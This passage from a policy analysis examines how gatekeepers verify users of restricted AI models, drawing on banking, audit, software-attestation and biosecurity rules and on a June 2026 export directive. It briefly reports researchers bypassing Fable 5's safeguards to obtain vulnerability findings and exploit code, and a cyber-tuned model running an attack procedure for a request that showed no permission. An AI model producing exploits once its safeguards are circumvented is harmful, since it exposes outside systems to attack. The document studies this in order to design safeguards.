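Adding a second, independent check, which 99% of honest and 10% of malicious applicants pass, lowers the probability to about 0.0005%, half the threshold. The benefit is then about 9,790 and the expected harm about 5,000, so granting access is worthwhile.

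| Checks | Honest users admitted | Malicious users admitted, on average | Chance that an approved user is malicious | Access is worthwhile if *H* is less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,990 | 10 | 0.1% | 1,000 × *B* |
| One | 9,890 | 0.5 | 0.005% | 20,000 × *B* |
| Two independent checks | 9,791 | 0.05 | 0.0005% | 196,000 × *B* |
| Two checks of the same document | 9,890 | 0.5 | 0.005% | 20,000 × *B* |

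The last row assumes that both checkers read the same letter in the same way. A forgery that fools the first will then fool the second, so the second check adds nothing. Checking different kinds of evidence can have the same problem, since one fraudster can obtain both a company registration and a business email account in an afternoon.

In practice, checks are often partly independent. In this example, the second check brings the risk below the threshold only if it stops at least about 80% of the malicious applicants who passed the first. Its success rate against malicious applicants in general could be very different, because those who passed the first check have already shown they can deceive someone.

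Philosophers have argued about a similar problem with experts. Goldman argued against simply counting how many experts hold each view, using the principle that an expert whose opinion is not independent of another's adds no weight to it. David Coady's *When experts disagree* (2006) argues that this principle is not true in general. Partly dependent checks in access schemes also give reason for caution about it. A second reader who knows what a genuine test contract looks like may catch a forgery that the first one missed, even though both read the same file. The second reader's value as a check depends on how often they would reject a malicious applicant whom the first had accepted.

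### Limits of the calculation

Nobody outside the companies knows how many applicants are malicious, and the companies may not know either, since an impostor who passes the checks looks legitimate in their records. If 100 of the 10,000 applicants were malicious instead of 10, the risk after both independent checks would again be about 0.005%, and the scheme would fail.

Attackers can also reapply and learn from earlier refusals. A 5% pass rate for malicious applicants covers only one attempt, but Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who applied up to ten times would have a 40% chance of getting in. A gatekeeper can limit this by linking repeated applications, but explaining its refusals in detail may make the next attempt more likely to succeed.

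The harm, *H*, is the most disputed number. It should include only the damage that a malicious user could not have done without access, so it shrinks as downloadable models catch up. In biology, someone who trusts the trial that found no significant uplift will choose a much smaller *H* than someone who worries about a pandemic. Comparing averages may also be wrong if one outcome is a catastrophe, since many people would give up a large expected benefit to avoid even a small chance of one.

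A gatekeeper whose estimates of *p* and *H* could each be off by a factor of ten cannot use the formula to decide a close case. It can still use the formula to find which assumptions its decision depends on, and to see that a check that stops most bad applicants may not be good enough.

Stricter checks also turn away more honest applicants, which *p* does not measure. In the example, the first check turns away 100 of them, and two independent checks turn away 199. If these are mostly people from small firms or from countries with unfamiliar paperwork, the scheme may be unfair even if it passes the calculation.

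### Granting access and skipping monitoring

A gatekeeper can rely on an attestation to admit a user, or to stop monitoring that user after admission. The manager's letter might justify admitting the contractor but not ending monitoring, because it describes her only when she starts. Monitoring can reveal that she later changed her mind, lost control of her account, or began testing another company's servers.

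Monitoring reduces *H*. Suppose it would prevent nine-tenths of the harm in the example. The harm of a wrong grant then falls from 100,000 to 10,000 times *B*, and the threshold rises to about 0.01%. The first check, which was too weak on its own, is now sufficient. If a gatekeeper gives up monitoring because the user passed that check, the check is no longer sufficient.

After two independent checks, monitoring would still prevent an expected harm of about 0.46 × *B* per user, or nearly half the benefit of access, so it would be worthwhile as long as its expense and other drawbacks came to less than that. One drawback is that a defender's prompts may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and stored prompts are a target for thieves. For some users, this could be a good reason to accept less monitoring and compensate with a less capable model or stronger evidence about the user.

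Monitoring also makes the original checks more valuable. Wybitul expects identity checks to work mainly by deterring misuse and leaving a trail for investigators. Neither works well if nobody records what the verified person did. The records can also show how often approved users turn out to be malicious, which is the number most needed for the calculation. A gatekeeper that admits users on attestations and then stops monitoring them will see no misuse whether the attestations were true or false, and it may mistake this for evidence that they were reliable.

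Sometimes the gatekeeper cannot monitor use of the model itself, because another company runs the model or the customer keeps the logs. It then has to rely on an attestation that someone else is monitoring. The attestation covers the whole length of the contract, so the gatekeeper needs continuing evidence that the monitoring is happening. For example, it could send an agreed test request that should raise an alarm, and check whether anyone contacts it.

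## What existing rules let gatekeepers take on trust

AI developers and cloud hosts have mostly had to decide for themselves when to accept another party's statements about a user. Banks, auditors, government buyers and sellers of radioactive materials faced similar decisions long before them, under rules that specify who may rely on whom. These rules differ on who is responsible for a false statement, and governments have since tightened or abandoned several of them.

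### Banks and each other's identity checks

A US bank must check a new customer's identity well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. Many customers have already been checked elsewhere, so banks asked the government to let them use one another's checks. The resulting rule, eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, allows this for customers who have, or are opening, an account or similar relationship with the other institution. The bank's reliance must be reasonable under the circumstances. The other institution must have a federal regulator and a legal duty to run an anti-money-laundering programme. It must also sign a contract requiring it to certify every year that it has implemented the programme and will carry out the identity checks the bank has specified.

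When the US Treasury issued the rule in 2003, it explained that a bank that meets these conditions would not be responsible if the other institution did the checks badly, as long as the bank could show that its reliance was reasonable and that it had the contract and certifications. If any condition is not met, the bank alone is responsible.

The bank gets no such protection when it uses an agent. A car dealer who arranges a loan for the bank may look at the buyer's driving licence, but the bank answers for the dealer's mistakes. FFIEC's *Customer Identification Program* (2021), part of the manual for US bank examiners, tells examiners to check whether a bank monitors its agents and to include some accounts opened by agents when they test a sample of new accounts.

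The international standard against money laundering, set by the intergovernmental Financial Action Task Force (FATF), is stricter for a bank that relies on a third party's checks. *Recommendation 17*, as published by FATF's Caribbean counterpart, CFATF, lets countries permit reliance on a supervised third party but leaves "the ultimate responsibility" with the institution that relies. That institution must obtain the identity information immediately and make sure that the third party will supply copies of the documents without delay when asked. It can rely on the third party to establish who the customer is, who owns or controls the customer, and what the relationship is for, but this rule doesn't let it hand over ongoing scrutiny of the customer's transactions, which FATF treats as a separate duty.

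Recommendation 17 also distinguishes reliance from outsourcing. A third party that a bank relies on usually has its own relationship with the customer and follows its own procedures, whereas an outsourced checker follows the bank's procedures under the bank's control.

Protection from liability gives a US bank a reason to stop repeating checks that another bank has done well, but it also gives the bank less reason to care how well the other bank does them. Regulators can accept this because they supervise both banks and can penalise the one that failed. Under FATF's approach, the relying bank still has a reason to care about the quality of the check, but some work is duplicated.

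Banks also rely on the governments that issue passports and driving licences. Banks told the Treasury that they had no way to authenticate these documents. The Treasury agreed that a bank need not investigate whether a document was validly issued, but it must take account of obvious signs of fraud. The Treasury also encouraged banks to check more than one kind of evidence, because identity theft was increasing and forged documents were easy to get.

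Regulators have struggled to maintain the requirement that the relied-on institution be supervised. Stockbrokers have a reliance rule much like the banks', and many of their customers come through investment advisers. The advisers had no legal duty to run an anti-money-laundering programme, so brokers could not rely on them. In February 2004 staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates both, wrote that they would not recommend action against a broker that treated a registered adviser as if it had this duty. The exception was due to lapse within a year, but staff kept renewing it because no rule for advisers took effect. The SEC's *No-Action Relief Under Broker-Dealer Customer Identification Program Rule* (2025) extended it to January 2028. The Treasury had adopted a rule for advisers in 2024 but then postponed its start to the same date.

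The exception has conditions. In one of its letters, the SEC expected brokers to investigate an adviser in proportion to the money-laundering risk that the adviser and its clients presented. The adviser also had to hand over its identity-check records promptly on request. These conditions replace some of what supervision would provide. But the exception was for one year, and brokers have now used it for more than two decades to rely on firms that no rule obliges to run the programme on which the original condition depended.

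### Reports on outsourced services

A software company's payroll supplier may calculate wages on its own computers, where the company's auditor cannot see how it prevents errors. The international auditing standard ISA 402 allows the auditor to use another auditor's report on the supplier, but the company's auditor must first consider whether that other auditor is competent and independent.

Such reports come in two types. In a type 1 report, the supplier's auditor gives an opinion on whether the supplier has described its controls fairly and designed them suitably, as of a particular date. In a type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year, and lists the tests and their results. Suppose the supplier requires two people to approve any change to a bank account number. A type 1 report can establish that this procedure existed on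 30 June, but only a type 2 report gives evidence that staff followed it from January to June.

The company's auditor remains fully responsible for the opinion on the accounts. Under ISA 402, the auditor normally cannot mention the other auditor's work in an unqualified report, because a reader might think the two auditors shared responsibility.

Cloud and software companies use the same two types in SOC 2 reports, which cover security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants introduced SOC 2 in 2011, after companies had misused an older report called SAS 70. SAS 70 reports covered controls that affect a customer's financial statements, but suppliers advertised themselves as "SAS 70 certified" as if that proved their systems were secure, so customers could draw the wrong conclusion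 even when the auditor's report was accurate.

SOC 2 reports also list controls that the supplier leaves to its customers. The payroll supplier's login controls may work only if customers promptly tell it when an employee leaves. If the software company forgets, a former employee can keep access to the payroll system even though the supplier's report is entirely true. The conclusions in an AI developer's report might similarly depend on each customer removing departed staff from the group allowed to use a restricted model. A gatekeeper would then need evidence about the customer as well as the developer's report.

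A report may also leave out the supplier's own suppliers, which auditors call the *carve-out method*. If an AI developer's report excluded its cloud host, a customer would have to get the host's report separately and check that the two fit together. The report also doesn't cover the time between the end of the tested period and the day the customer reads it. Suppliers often cover this gap with a *bridge letter*, in which their own managers state that nothing important has changed, so the customer may have only the supplier's word for the most recent months.

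### Signed statements from software producers

The US government tried a much simpler attestation for the software it bought. Under a 2022 policy, federal agencies could use most commercial software only if its producer attested to following certain secure development practices. Producers had until 11 June 2024 to submit the attestation form for critical software and until 11 September for the rest, according to DEVOPSdigest's *Assessing the Response (or Lack Thereof) to the Secure Software Attestation Form*.

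*Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, required a software producer's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, to sign the form. The signatory attested that the company kept its development environments separate and protected, required multi-factor login, recorded where its code came from, and looked for vulnerabilities before each release. If the producer instead attached an assessment from an approved outside body, nobody at the company had to sign. A producer that could not attest to every practice could list the gaps and submit a plan for closing them, but the agency using the software then had to ask the White House budget office for an extension or waiver.

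CISA estimated that the form would take 3 hours and 20 minutes to complete, including gathering the data, which is little time to find out how every development team in a large company works. The wording made signing easier, because the signatory attested "to the best of my knowledge" and the company had to maintain records of its code's origins only "to the greatest extent feasible". An investigator could disprove the claim about multi-factor login by finding a system without it, but would struggle to disprove a claim about feasibility.

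The form dealt sensibly with outdated attestations by binding the producer for later versions of the software until the producer notified the agencies that its practices no longer complied. An AI developer could make the same commitment about its safeguards, though the customer would still depend on the developer to notice and admit a change. The form also warned that wilfully false information might violate 18 U.S.C. § 1001, the federal law against false statements to the government. An executive who signed in good faith after a careless inquiry would probably be safe from prosecution under that law.

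In *Executive Order 14144*, issued in January 2025 shortly before he left office, Biden (2025) wrote that some software suppliers had committed to security practices but left well-known, exploitable flaws in their products. The order would have required suppliers to send CISA evidence supporting their signed attestations. CISA would have checked a sample, and the national cyber director would have published the results, including the suppliers' names. The order also encouraged the director to refer failures to the Attorney General.

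None of this got far enough to show how many of the attestations were true. A later executive order removed the attestation provisions, according to the National Law Review. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) reports that when the plan to write the form into procurement rules was withdrawn, many in the industry took this as a sign that the new administration disliked it. The budget office rescinded the original requirement on 23 January 2026. Its director called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security (Vought, 2026, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*).

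Agencies may still use the form, and they may write contracts that let them ask for a *software bill of materials*, a list of a program's components. Vought makes each agency head ultimately responsible for the security of the software on the agency's network, and tells agencies to validate their suppliers' security based on a risk assessment. In *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the new approach as ad hoc and therefore expects more uncertainty for sellers.

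Both administrations thought a signed form was too weak but drew opposite conclusions. Biden's plan to check a sample of the forms would have cost money but could have shown whether they deserved any trust. Letting each agency set its own requirements suits agencies with skilled staff, but others may ask for the same form as before, or for nothing. Suppliers may also have to answer different questions about the same product, which the common form was supposed to prevent.

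### Gene synthesis and radioactive materials

Laboratories order synthetic DNA from companies that can refuse a dangerous sequence or a suspicious customer. Under a 2024 US framework meant to encourage such screening, federally funded scientists would have to buy from providers that attested to following its screening practices. The laboratory, as the relying party, could satisfy this rule with a provider's statement that it had no practical way to verify.

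The purchasing requirement took effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later an executive order directed the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and to make the new version "verifiable". The deadline passed without a replacement. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan called for mechanisms to enforce screening in place of voluntary attestation. The original scheme had hardly begun by then, so it provides little evidence about whether providers' attestations were true.

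The May 2025 order also provided for tougher penalties for research institutions. Its enforcement terms make compliance material to the government's decision to pay under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from someone who knowingly makes a false claim for money. An insider can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. An institution that breaks the rules can also lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. These penalties fall on laboratories that take federal money, so a provider with only private customers could ignore them.

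The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has used fake companies to test what happens when sellers of radioactive materials trust a buyer's licence. In 2007, its investigators obtained a genuine licence for a fake company, altered copies of it, and got sellers to accept orders for more than the regulator had authorised. In 2016, they applied for licences for three fake companies. Officials rejected two but licensed the third, and a seller again accepted an altered copy.

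The licensing authority had not discovered that the company was fake, and the sellers had accepted a copy of the licence without confirming it with the authority. Regulators responded to the first problem by inspecting new applicants more closely. For the second, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required sellers of the more dangerous quantities to confirm a licence with the authority that issued it or through a central verification system. The 2016 investigators had stayed below the quantities this rule covered, and GAO recommended extending it.

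A gatekeeper that checks a licence with its issuer can detect an altered copy or a lapsed licence, but not a licence that the issuer should have refused. Similarly, AWS could catch a forged or expired approval by asking OpenAI whether a customer's approval is current, but it wouldn't catch a lie that OpenAI believed when it approved the customer.

### What AI laws oblige developers to tell customers

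Under the EU's AI Act, a company that builds a model into a system and puts that system on the market is a "provider" of the system, while a company that only uses a system is a "deployer". Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that intend to build the models into their own AI systems. The documentation must help these companies understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own duties under the Act. Article 53 gives no equivalent right to companies that only use another company's system.

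Annex XII lists the minimum contents: the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, release date, architecture and size, accepted inputs, licence, technical requirements for integration, and information about its training data. Adversarial testing results are covered by a different annex, which sets out what developers of the most powerful models must document for regulators. A security firm that builds a product on such a model is therefore entitled to know how much text the model accepts at once. To get the refusal rate for malicious requests, the firm would have to argue that it needs the figure to understand the model's limitations. The developer could reply that the figure is a trade secret, which the Act protects.

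Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to publish a contact address and supply the information these companies need, normally within 14 days of a request. They also agree to keep the documentation up to date and control its quality. These commitments do not provide independent confirmation that the information is accurate.

Article 25 covers high-risk systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure, but the Act's duties for these systems do not apply yet. Once they do, the maker of such a system and the suppliers of its components must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the maker needs to comply. A company that buys a system can also become legally responsible as its provider, for example by changing the system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate and hand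 over information, unless it had clearly ruled out that kind of change.

US state laws deal more directly with false statements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also covers false statements and leaves enforcement to the state.

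These laws make a developer's safety claims somewhat more credible, since lying about them can now be expensive. But SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so a developer that exaggerated how often its model refuses to help steal passwords might not violate the ban, even if a customer relied on the figure. SB 53 also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, which would cover many mistaken predictions about safeguards. For a developer with billions in revenue, a $1 million penalty may matter less than the publicity.

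### Whether reliance is a defence

Suppose the developer assures the software company that a restricted model's safeguards block attacks on outside systems, and the company then builds the model into a product for its clients. The safeguards fail, and one client uses the product to shut down a competitor. The company would like to argue that it reasonably believed the developer.

Among these regimes, only the US banking rule clearly protects a party that reasonably relied on another. The EU AI Act contains no such defence, though regulators setting a fine must consider whether a violation was intentional or negligent, so a well-documented decision to trust the developer might reduce the penalty. SB 53's good-faith exemption protects the developer that made the statement but not a customer that repeated it. In a negligence case, a court might treat a company's careful reliance as evidence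 of reasonable care, but the company could not count on this.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify AI developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary and would protect developers from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball wants several such bodies to compete, with safeguards to stop them from attracting developers by being lenient.

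The proposal would give developers a reason to accept outside checks before anything goes wrong, but it protects the upstream party. In the example, the victim could no longer sue the developer for the client's misuse and might sue the software company instead. If the software company had relied on the certificate, it would then be worse off unless the protection also covered deployers or its contract required the developer to reimburse it.

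Companies mostly use contracts to fill this gap. A developer can warrant that its statements about the model are accurate, or give an *indemnity*, a promise to cover certain losses if someone makes a claim against the customer. Standard terms for AI services commonly include an indemnity against copyright claims. They also tend to disclaim promises about the model's performance and cap the supplier's liability, often at about a year's fees. If the software company pays $300,000 a year and the shutdown costs it $6 million, a cap of one year's fees would leave it with $5.7 million of the loss.

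Usually only a large customer can negotiate a higher cap. Even an uncapped indemnity only moves money between the two companies. The victim can still sue the software company, and the indemnity is worthless if the developer can't pay. Contract terms that provide information may therefore be more useful than an indemnity that will never cover the worst case. The software company could ask for notice before the developer weakens a safeguard, the test results for the exact version it uses, and the right to suspend its product without penalty if either fails to arrive.

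The same reasoning applies when the false statement comes from the user. OpenAI can cut off an organisation that lied on its application, and might be able to sue it for breach of contract or fraud. Federal false-statement law mainly protects the government. It might apply when the US government takes part in the decision, as with Anthropic's Specialized Access, but a lie told only to a private company would generally fall under other laws.

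### What AI gatekeepers can borrow

Confirming an approval with its issuer is the easiest of these practices to copy. A developer could let cloud hosts look up whether a customer's approval is current, which models it covers, and what restrictions apply. A lookup would be more reliable than a letter or a badge, and it would show immediately when the developer had withdrawn an approval.

FATF's distinction between reliance and outsourcing also helps determine who should be responsible for what. Persona verifies businesses as part of OpenAI's own application process, so OpenAI should answer for Persona's mistakes as a bank answers for the car dealer's. When AWS admits a customer because OpenAI has approved it, AWS is relying on OpenAI, which has its own relationship with the customer and follows its own procedures. Under FATF's conditions, AWS would then have to hold the basic identity information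 itself and be able to get the supporting documents without delay. Some customers would object to the extra copies of their records, which would also increase the risk of theft.

Type 2 reports suit claims about continuing behaviour, such as a claim that a customer reviews its staff's access every month. They are less suited to claims about models, because a developer may replace the model before the auditor has finished testing it. Annual certification has the same weakness. A bank's identity procedures may stay much the same for a year, but OpenAI changed the scope of Blue approval within months. A certification for AI access should therefore name the model version and expire when that version or its safeguards change.

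Banks also have an easier fact to establish, the customer's identity, which is the same at every bank. They all collect a name, address and identification number, plus a date of birth for individuals. An AI gatekeeper also needs to know what the user intends to do, and developers have no common standard for assessing that. OpenAI's Red approval and Anthropic's Red Team Access have similar names but different conditions, so a host could not safely accept one as a substitute for the other.

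The biggest difference is supervision. A US bank may rely on another institution's identity checks because a regulator supervises that institution and the law requires the institution to run a programme against the danger the checks are meant to reduce. Examiners can review a sample of accounts to see whether staff did the checks. None of the AI laws described above specifically tasks a regulator with examining how developers or cloud hosts vet their users. A host that accepts a developer's approval is therefore more like a broker relying on an investment adviser than a bank relying on another bank. Until someone supervises the vetting, the host should remain responsible for whom it admits and should investigate the developer's process in proportion to the harm a wrongly approved user could do.

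## Checking claims about users and their purposes

A developer that vets its users has to establish who each one is, whether they belong to the organisation they name, whether they have permission to do the work, and whether they will use the model as they say. Each of these is harder to establish than the one before. A passport is strong evidence of who someone is, but no document can prove how they will use the model, because that hasn't happened yet.

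### Identity

According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, individuals must show a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, screenshots or digital IDs, which are easier to alter or share. Someone applying on behalf of an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

A successful identity check shows that the person at the camera resembles the photo on a document that looks genuine. The check is cheap, and it lets the developer recognise a banned user who applies again. It fails if a forged document is good enough, or if a real person with a real passport applies on someone else's behalf. It also establishes only the details on the document. A driving licence gives a name and date of birth but usually not a nationality, which became important in June 2026.

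### Affiliation

The simplest test of whether someone works for an organisation is to send a message to their work email address. This takes seconds and shows that the applicant can read mail sent there. But a former employee may still have a working account, and a fraudster can register a domain that differs from a real company's by one letter. A developer can catch a lookalike domain by finding the organisation's website independently instead of following the applicant's link.

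Anthropic accepts an organisation's application only from an owner or administrator of its account. Customers who use Claude through a cloud company must also run a command in their cloud account to prove that they administer it, so Anthropic doesn't have to trust a letter saying so. Anthropic must still check that the company is real, because a fraudster could run the command from a newly opened account.

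Someone can work for a company without being on its security team. For Red Team Access, an in-house team gives its name, leader and approximate size, and the administrator may add only members of that team. Anthropic does not ask for a staff list, so it relies on the administrator not to add colleagues from other departments.

### Evidence from biologists

Carter and Butchello's framework for biological tools covers the first two of these questions and part of the fourth. It adds checks as a tool's risk level rises. The table lists the main kinds of evidence for access to the full model and how each could mislead.

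| Evidence | Used from | What it can establish | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional email | Level 2 | The applicant can read mail at that address | A former employee or a thief can read it too |
| Government identification | Level 3 | The applicant matches an official document | The document is forged, or the applicant is a front for someone else |
| Publication record | Level 3 | A scientist of that name does relevant work | An impostor borrows the name, and a newcomer has no record |
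| Grant or other project documents | Level 4 | Someone approved or funded a project that needs the tool | The project is real, but the applicant also has another use in mind |
| A second contact at the institution | Level 4 | A colleague knows about the project | The colleague is an accomplice, or the applicant supplied a false number |

Carter and Butchello offer these as options and leave room for judgement. At level 2, a member of a relevant group could qualify without an institutional email. At level 3, a phone or video call can replace the government ID, and a reasonable explanation can replace publications. Level 3 applicants would also complete training on preventing misuse, if a suitable course exists.

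Software can do most of the level 2 checks, but even these may lapse at a university laboratory where staff change often. Levels 3 and 4 need people who can read a grant or phone a department. One small organisation that Carter and Butchello studied expected to spend staff time on every user and possibly to pay legal fees for its data agreements. A research funder could check the scientists it already supports more cheaply, because it has their project plans on file.

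Companies that make synthetic DNA often go further when a customer orders a sequence resembling part of a pathogen or toxin. They may ask for documents proving that the customer's institution is legitimate, along with signed approval from its biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello ask less of design tool users because the tools supply no physical material, but they suggest extra oversight for tools connected to laboratory robots. Their argument is reasonable as long as someone checks customers again when they order DNA. The US government missed its own 2025 deadline for new rules on that later check, so a developer should not assume it will happen.

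### Permission to test a system

A security tester can get consent from the owner of the server being attacked. This kind of consent hardly arises in biology, because a virus species has no owner who could permit its redesign. The nearest equivalent is approval from the scientist's institution, which shows that someone has reviewed the work but does not remove the need for a victim's consent.

Most of the evidence that Anthropic collects for Red Team Access concerns a team's standing and skill. An in-house team can cite its company's ISO 27001 certificate or a bug bounty programme, running for at least a year, that pays outsiders to report flaws. It can also show its members' certifications or a redacted report of an earlier test. This evidence helps distinguish professionals from impostors, but a certified tester can still attack a server they are not authorised to test.

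In-house and government teams confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This confirmation describes a procedure, so it doesn't prove that anyone has approved a particular test. To get that proof, Anthropic would have to collect a letter for every test and telephone the owner of every system, which would take hours each time. It already misses its two-week target for Red Team decisions because of high demand.

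An easier check is to ask the applicant to place a random code on the server or in the domain's public records. This proves that the applicant controls the system, which usually means they have permission. But an intruder who has already broken in could pass, and the software company would fail the check for its supplier's payroll system even with the supplier's written consent. In that case, the gatekeeper would need the supplier to place the code.

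An example OpenAI published in May shows why these checks need to be accurate. A user asked the model to try an exploit on a live target, giving its web address but not its owner. GPT-5.5 with trusted access offered only to help the user check systems they owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber produced a working attack procedure and ran it successfully against a test service. The published request contained no evidence of permission, so the difference came from what OpenAI had already decided about the two accounts.

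A gatekeeper could attach a list of approved addresses and dates to an account and block attacks on other addresses or at other times. That works best when the model carries out the attack itself. If the model only writes the exploit, the user can run the code elsewhere, and the gatekeeper will never see the target.

### Purpose

The gene-therapy company's scientist can point to a grant, a laboratory's approval and a colleague who has read the research plan. These establish that she has a legitimate project that needs the tool, but not that she will use it only for that project or that her intentions won't change later. When she applies, the gatekeeper can't yet observe how she uses the tool and has only documents about what she intends.

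The documents are still useful because a false grant takes more effort to produce than a false sentence on a form, and a funder can confirm whether the grant exists. They also give the gatekeeper something to compare with the applicant's later use. Suppose she says she will use a general protein-design tool to redesign the outer shell of one gene-therapy virus, and she sends about 40 requests a week. If she then sends 3,000 requests in a weekend about an influenza protein, the host can pause the account and telephone her colleague. If she had applied for "biomedical research", the same requests would have fit her stated purpose.

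Carter and Butchello suggest further checks on heavy users, and a few participants in their project raised the possibility of involving the police where warranted. But an alarm often has an innocent explanation, since scientists follow unexpected results and an outbreak can suddenly change a laboratory's work. A narrow statement of purpose makes monitoring more informative but also causes more false alarms. The gatekeeper can reduce the harm from these by letting users update the statement and by asking questions before cutting off anyone's access.

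Monitoring is also limited to what the user asks and what the model returns. It doesn't cover what happens afterwards in the laboratory or on another computer, so someone whose harmful project requires exactly the same requests as the stated one will look honest throughout.

### The nationality order of June 2026

The US government tested the limits of user checks when it made access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, depend on nationality. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report.

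On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the US, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that day, announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers. Anthropic said that the directive did not specify the security concern, that the bypass was narrow, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It had a commercial interest in calling the bypass minor. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

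*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Even if every user had passed Anthropic's ordinary identity checks, the company could not have confirmed all their nationalities, since it accepts driving licences. A foreign passport might not have shown whether the order covered a user either, because US export rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens.

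Anthropic also could not see many of its individual users. An engineer might use Fable 5 through a tool her employer had built, in which case Anthropic saw only the employer's account. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies might have to control such indirect access by foreign staff and contractors. It described the directive as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. To keep serving US citizens that evening, Anthropic would have needed every business customer to vouch for the nationality of its staff.

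Some users connected the directive with a new privacy policy under which Anthropic may ask people to confirm their age or identity. The timing makes a connection unlikely, because PPC Land reports that the policy was published on 8 June, four days before the directive, although it took effect on 8 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, citing TechCrunch, dates an updated identity-verification policy to 17 June, which may refer to a revised help page. *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, an anonymous user's comparison on Diffchecker, shows that Anthropic already asked for a photo ID and selfie in April and mainly changed the passage on banned accounts.

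According to Gizmodo, an Anthropic engineer said the update was "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout" and applied to few users. It could not have solved the problem anyway, because Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the changes to consumer accounts, which leaves out the businesses whose staff were hardest to identify.

Access returned in two stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Anthropic said these were a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, the government lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Anthropic continued to negotiate wider access to Mythos 5.

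Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own measurement, blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also stopped more harmless coding requests. The company made four commitments to the government:

- early access to powerful models and their safeguards, so that officials can test them before release
- prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
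- staff and computing power for joint security research
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to a BBC report cited in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. None of the published terms requires Anthropic to check nationality. The problem was a weakness in the safeguards that a US citizen could have exploited as easily as a foreigner, and the settlement dealt with those safeguards. The government probably framed the order around nationality because export law works that way and allowed it to act at once.

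When a rule takes effect immediately and depends on an attribute that a provider has never verified, the provider can comply only by shutting out everyone it can't classify. For a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, this meant shutting out every user. A workable rule would specify what evidence is acceptable and who checks people who use the model through an employer, and would allow time for those checks. A list of approved organisations, like the one for Mythos 5, is much easier to apply. Collecting everyone's nationality in case of a future order would also have made compliance possible, but it would have greatly reduced users' privacy to record an attribute that is a poor indicator of intent.

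### Proving one fact without revealing the rest

A reusable credential could let users show an attribute like nationality without giving every AI company a copy of their passport. An issuer that has already checked the person, such as a passport office or university, signs a set of facts about them. The person stores the signed file on a phone and shows a gatekeeper only the fact it needs.

One common design uses the hashes described earlier. The issuer pairs each fact *v*<sub>i</sub> (for example, "nationality: Canadian") with a random number *r*<sub>i</sub> and computes

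*h*<sub>i</sub> = *H*(*r*<sub>i</sub>, *v*<sub>i</sub>)

where *H* is the hash function. It signs the list of hashes and gives the user the list, the facts and the random numbers. To prove her nationality, the user sends the signed list with that one fact and its random number. The gatekeeper recomputes the hash, finds it on the list and checks the issuer's signature. The remaining hashes don't reveal her name or date of birth. Without the random numbers they would protect little, because anyone could hash each of the world's roughly 200 nationalities and see which one matched.

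The issuer can stop a thief from using a copied credential by tying it to a secret key in the user's phone, which must sign a new challenge each time the credential is used. Two gatekeepers could still compare records and recognise the same signed list. To prevent this, the issuer can supply many single-use copies, or the user can send a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she holds a valid credential with the required fact without revealing the list or the signature.

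Anthropic already accepts upstream attestations of age. A user with the Yoti identity app can share a verified "over 18" attribute, and Anthropic receives only a pass or fail. But for identity checks, it still requires a physical document and does not accept mobile driving licences.

Employers could sign short-lived credentials for their testing teams, system owners could sign permissions that list addresses and dates, and an ethics board could sign its approval of a project. These credentials would make the first three questions easier to answer. The fourth would still require monitoring, because nobody could certify what the user will do next month.

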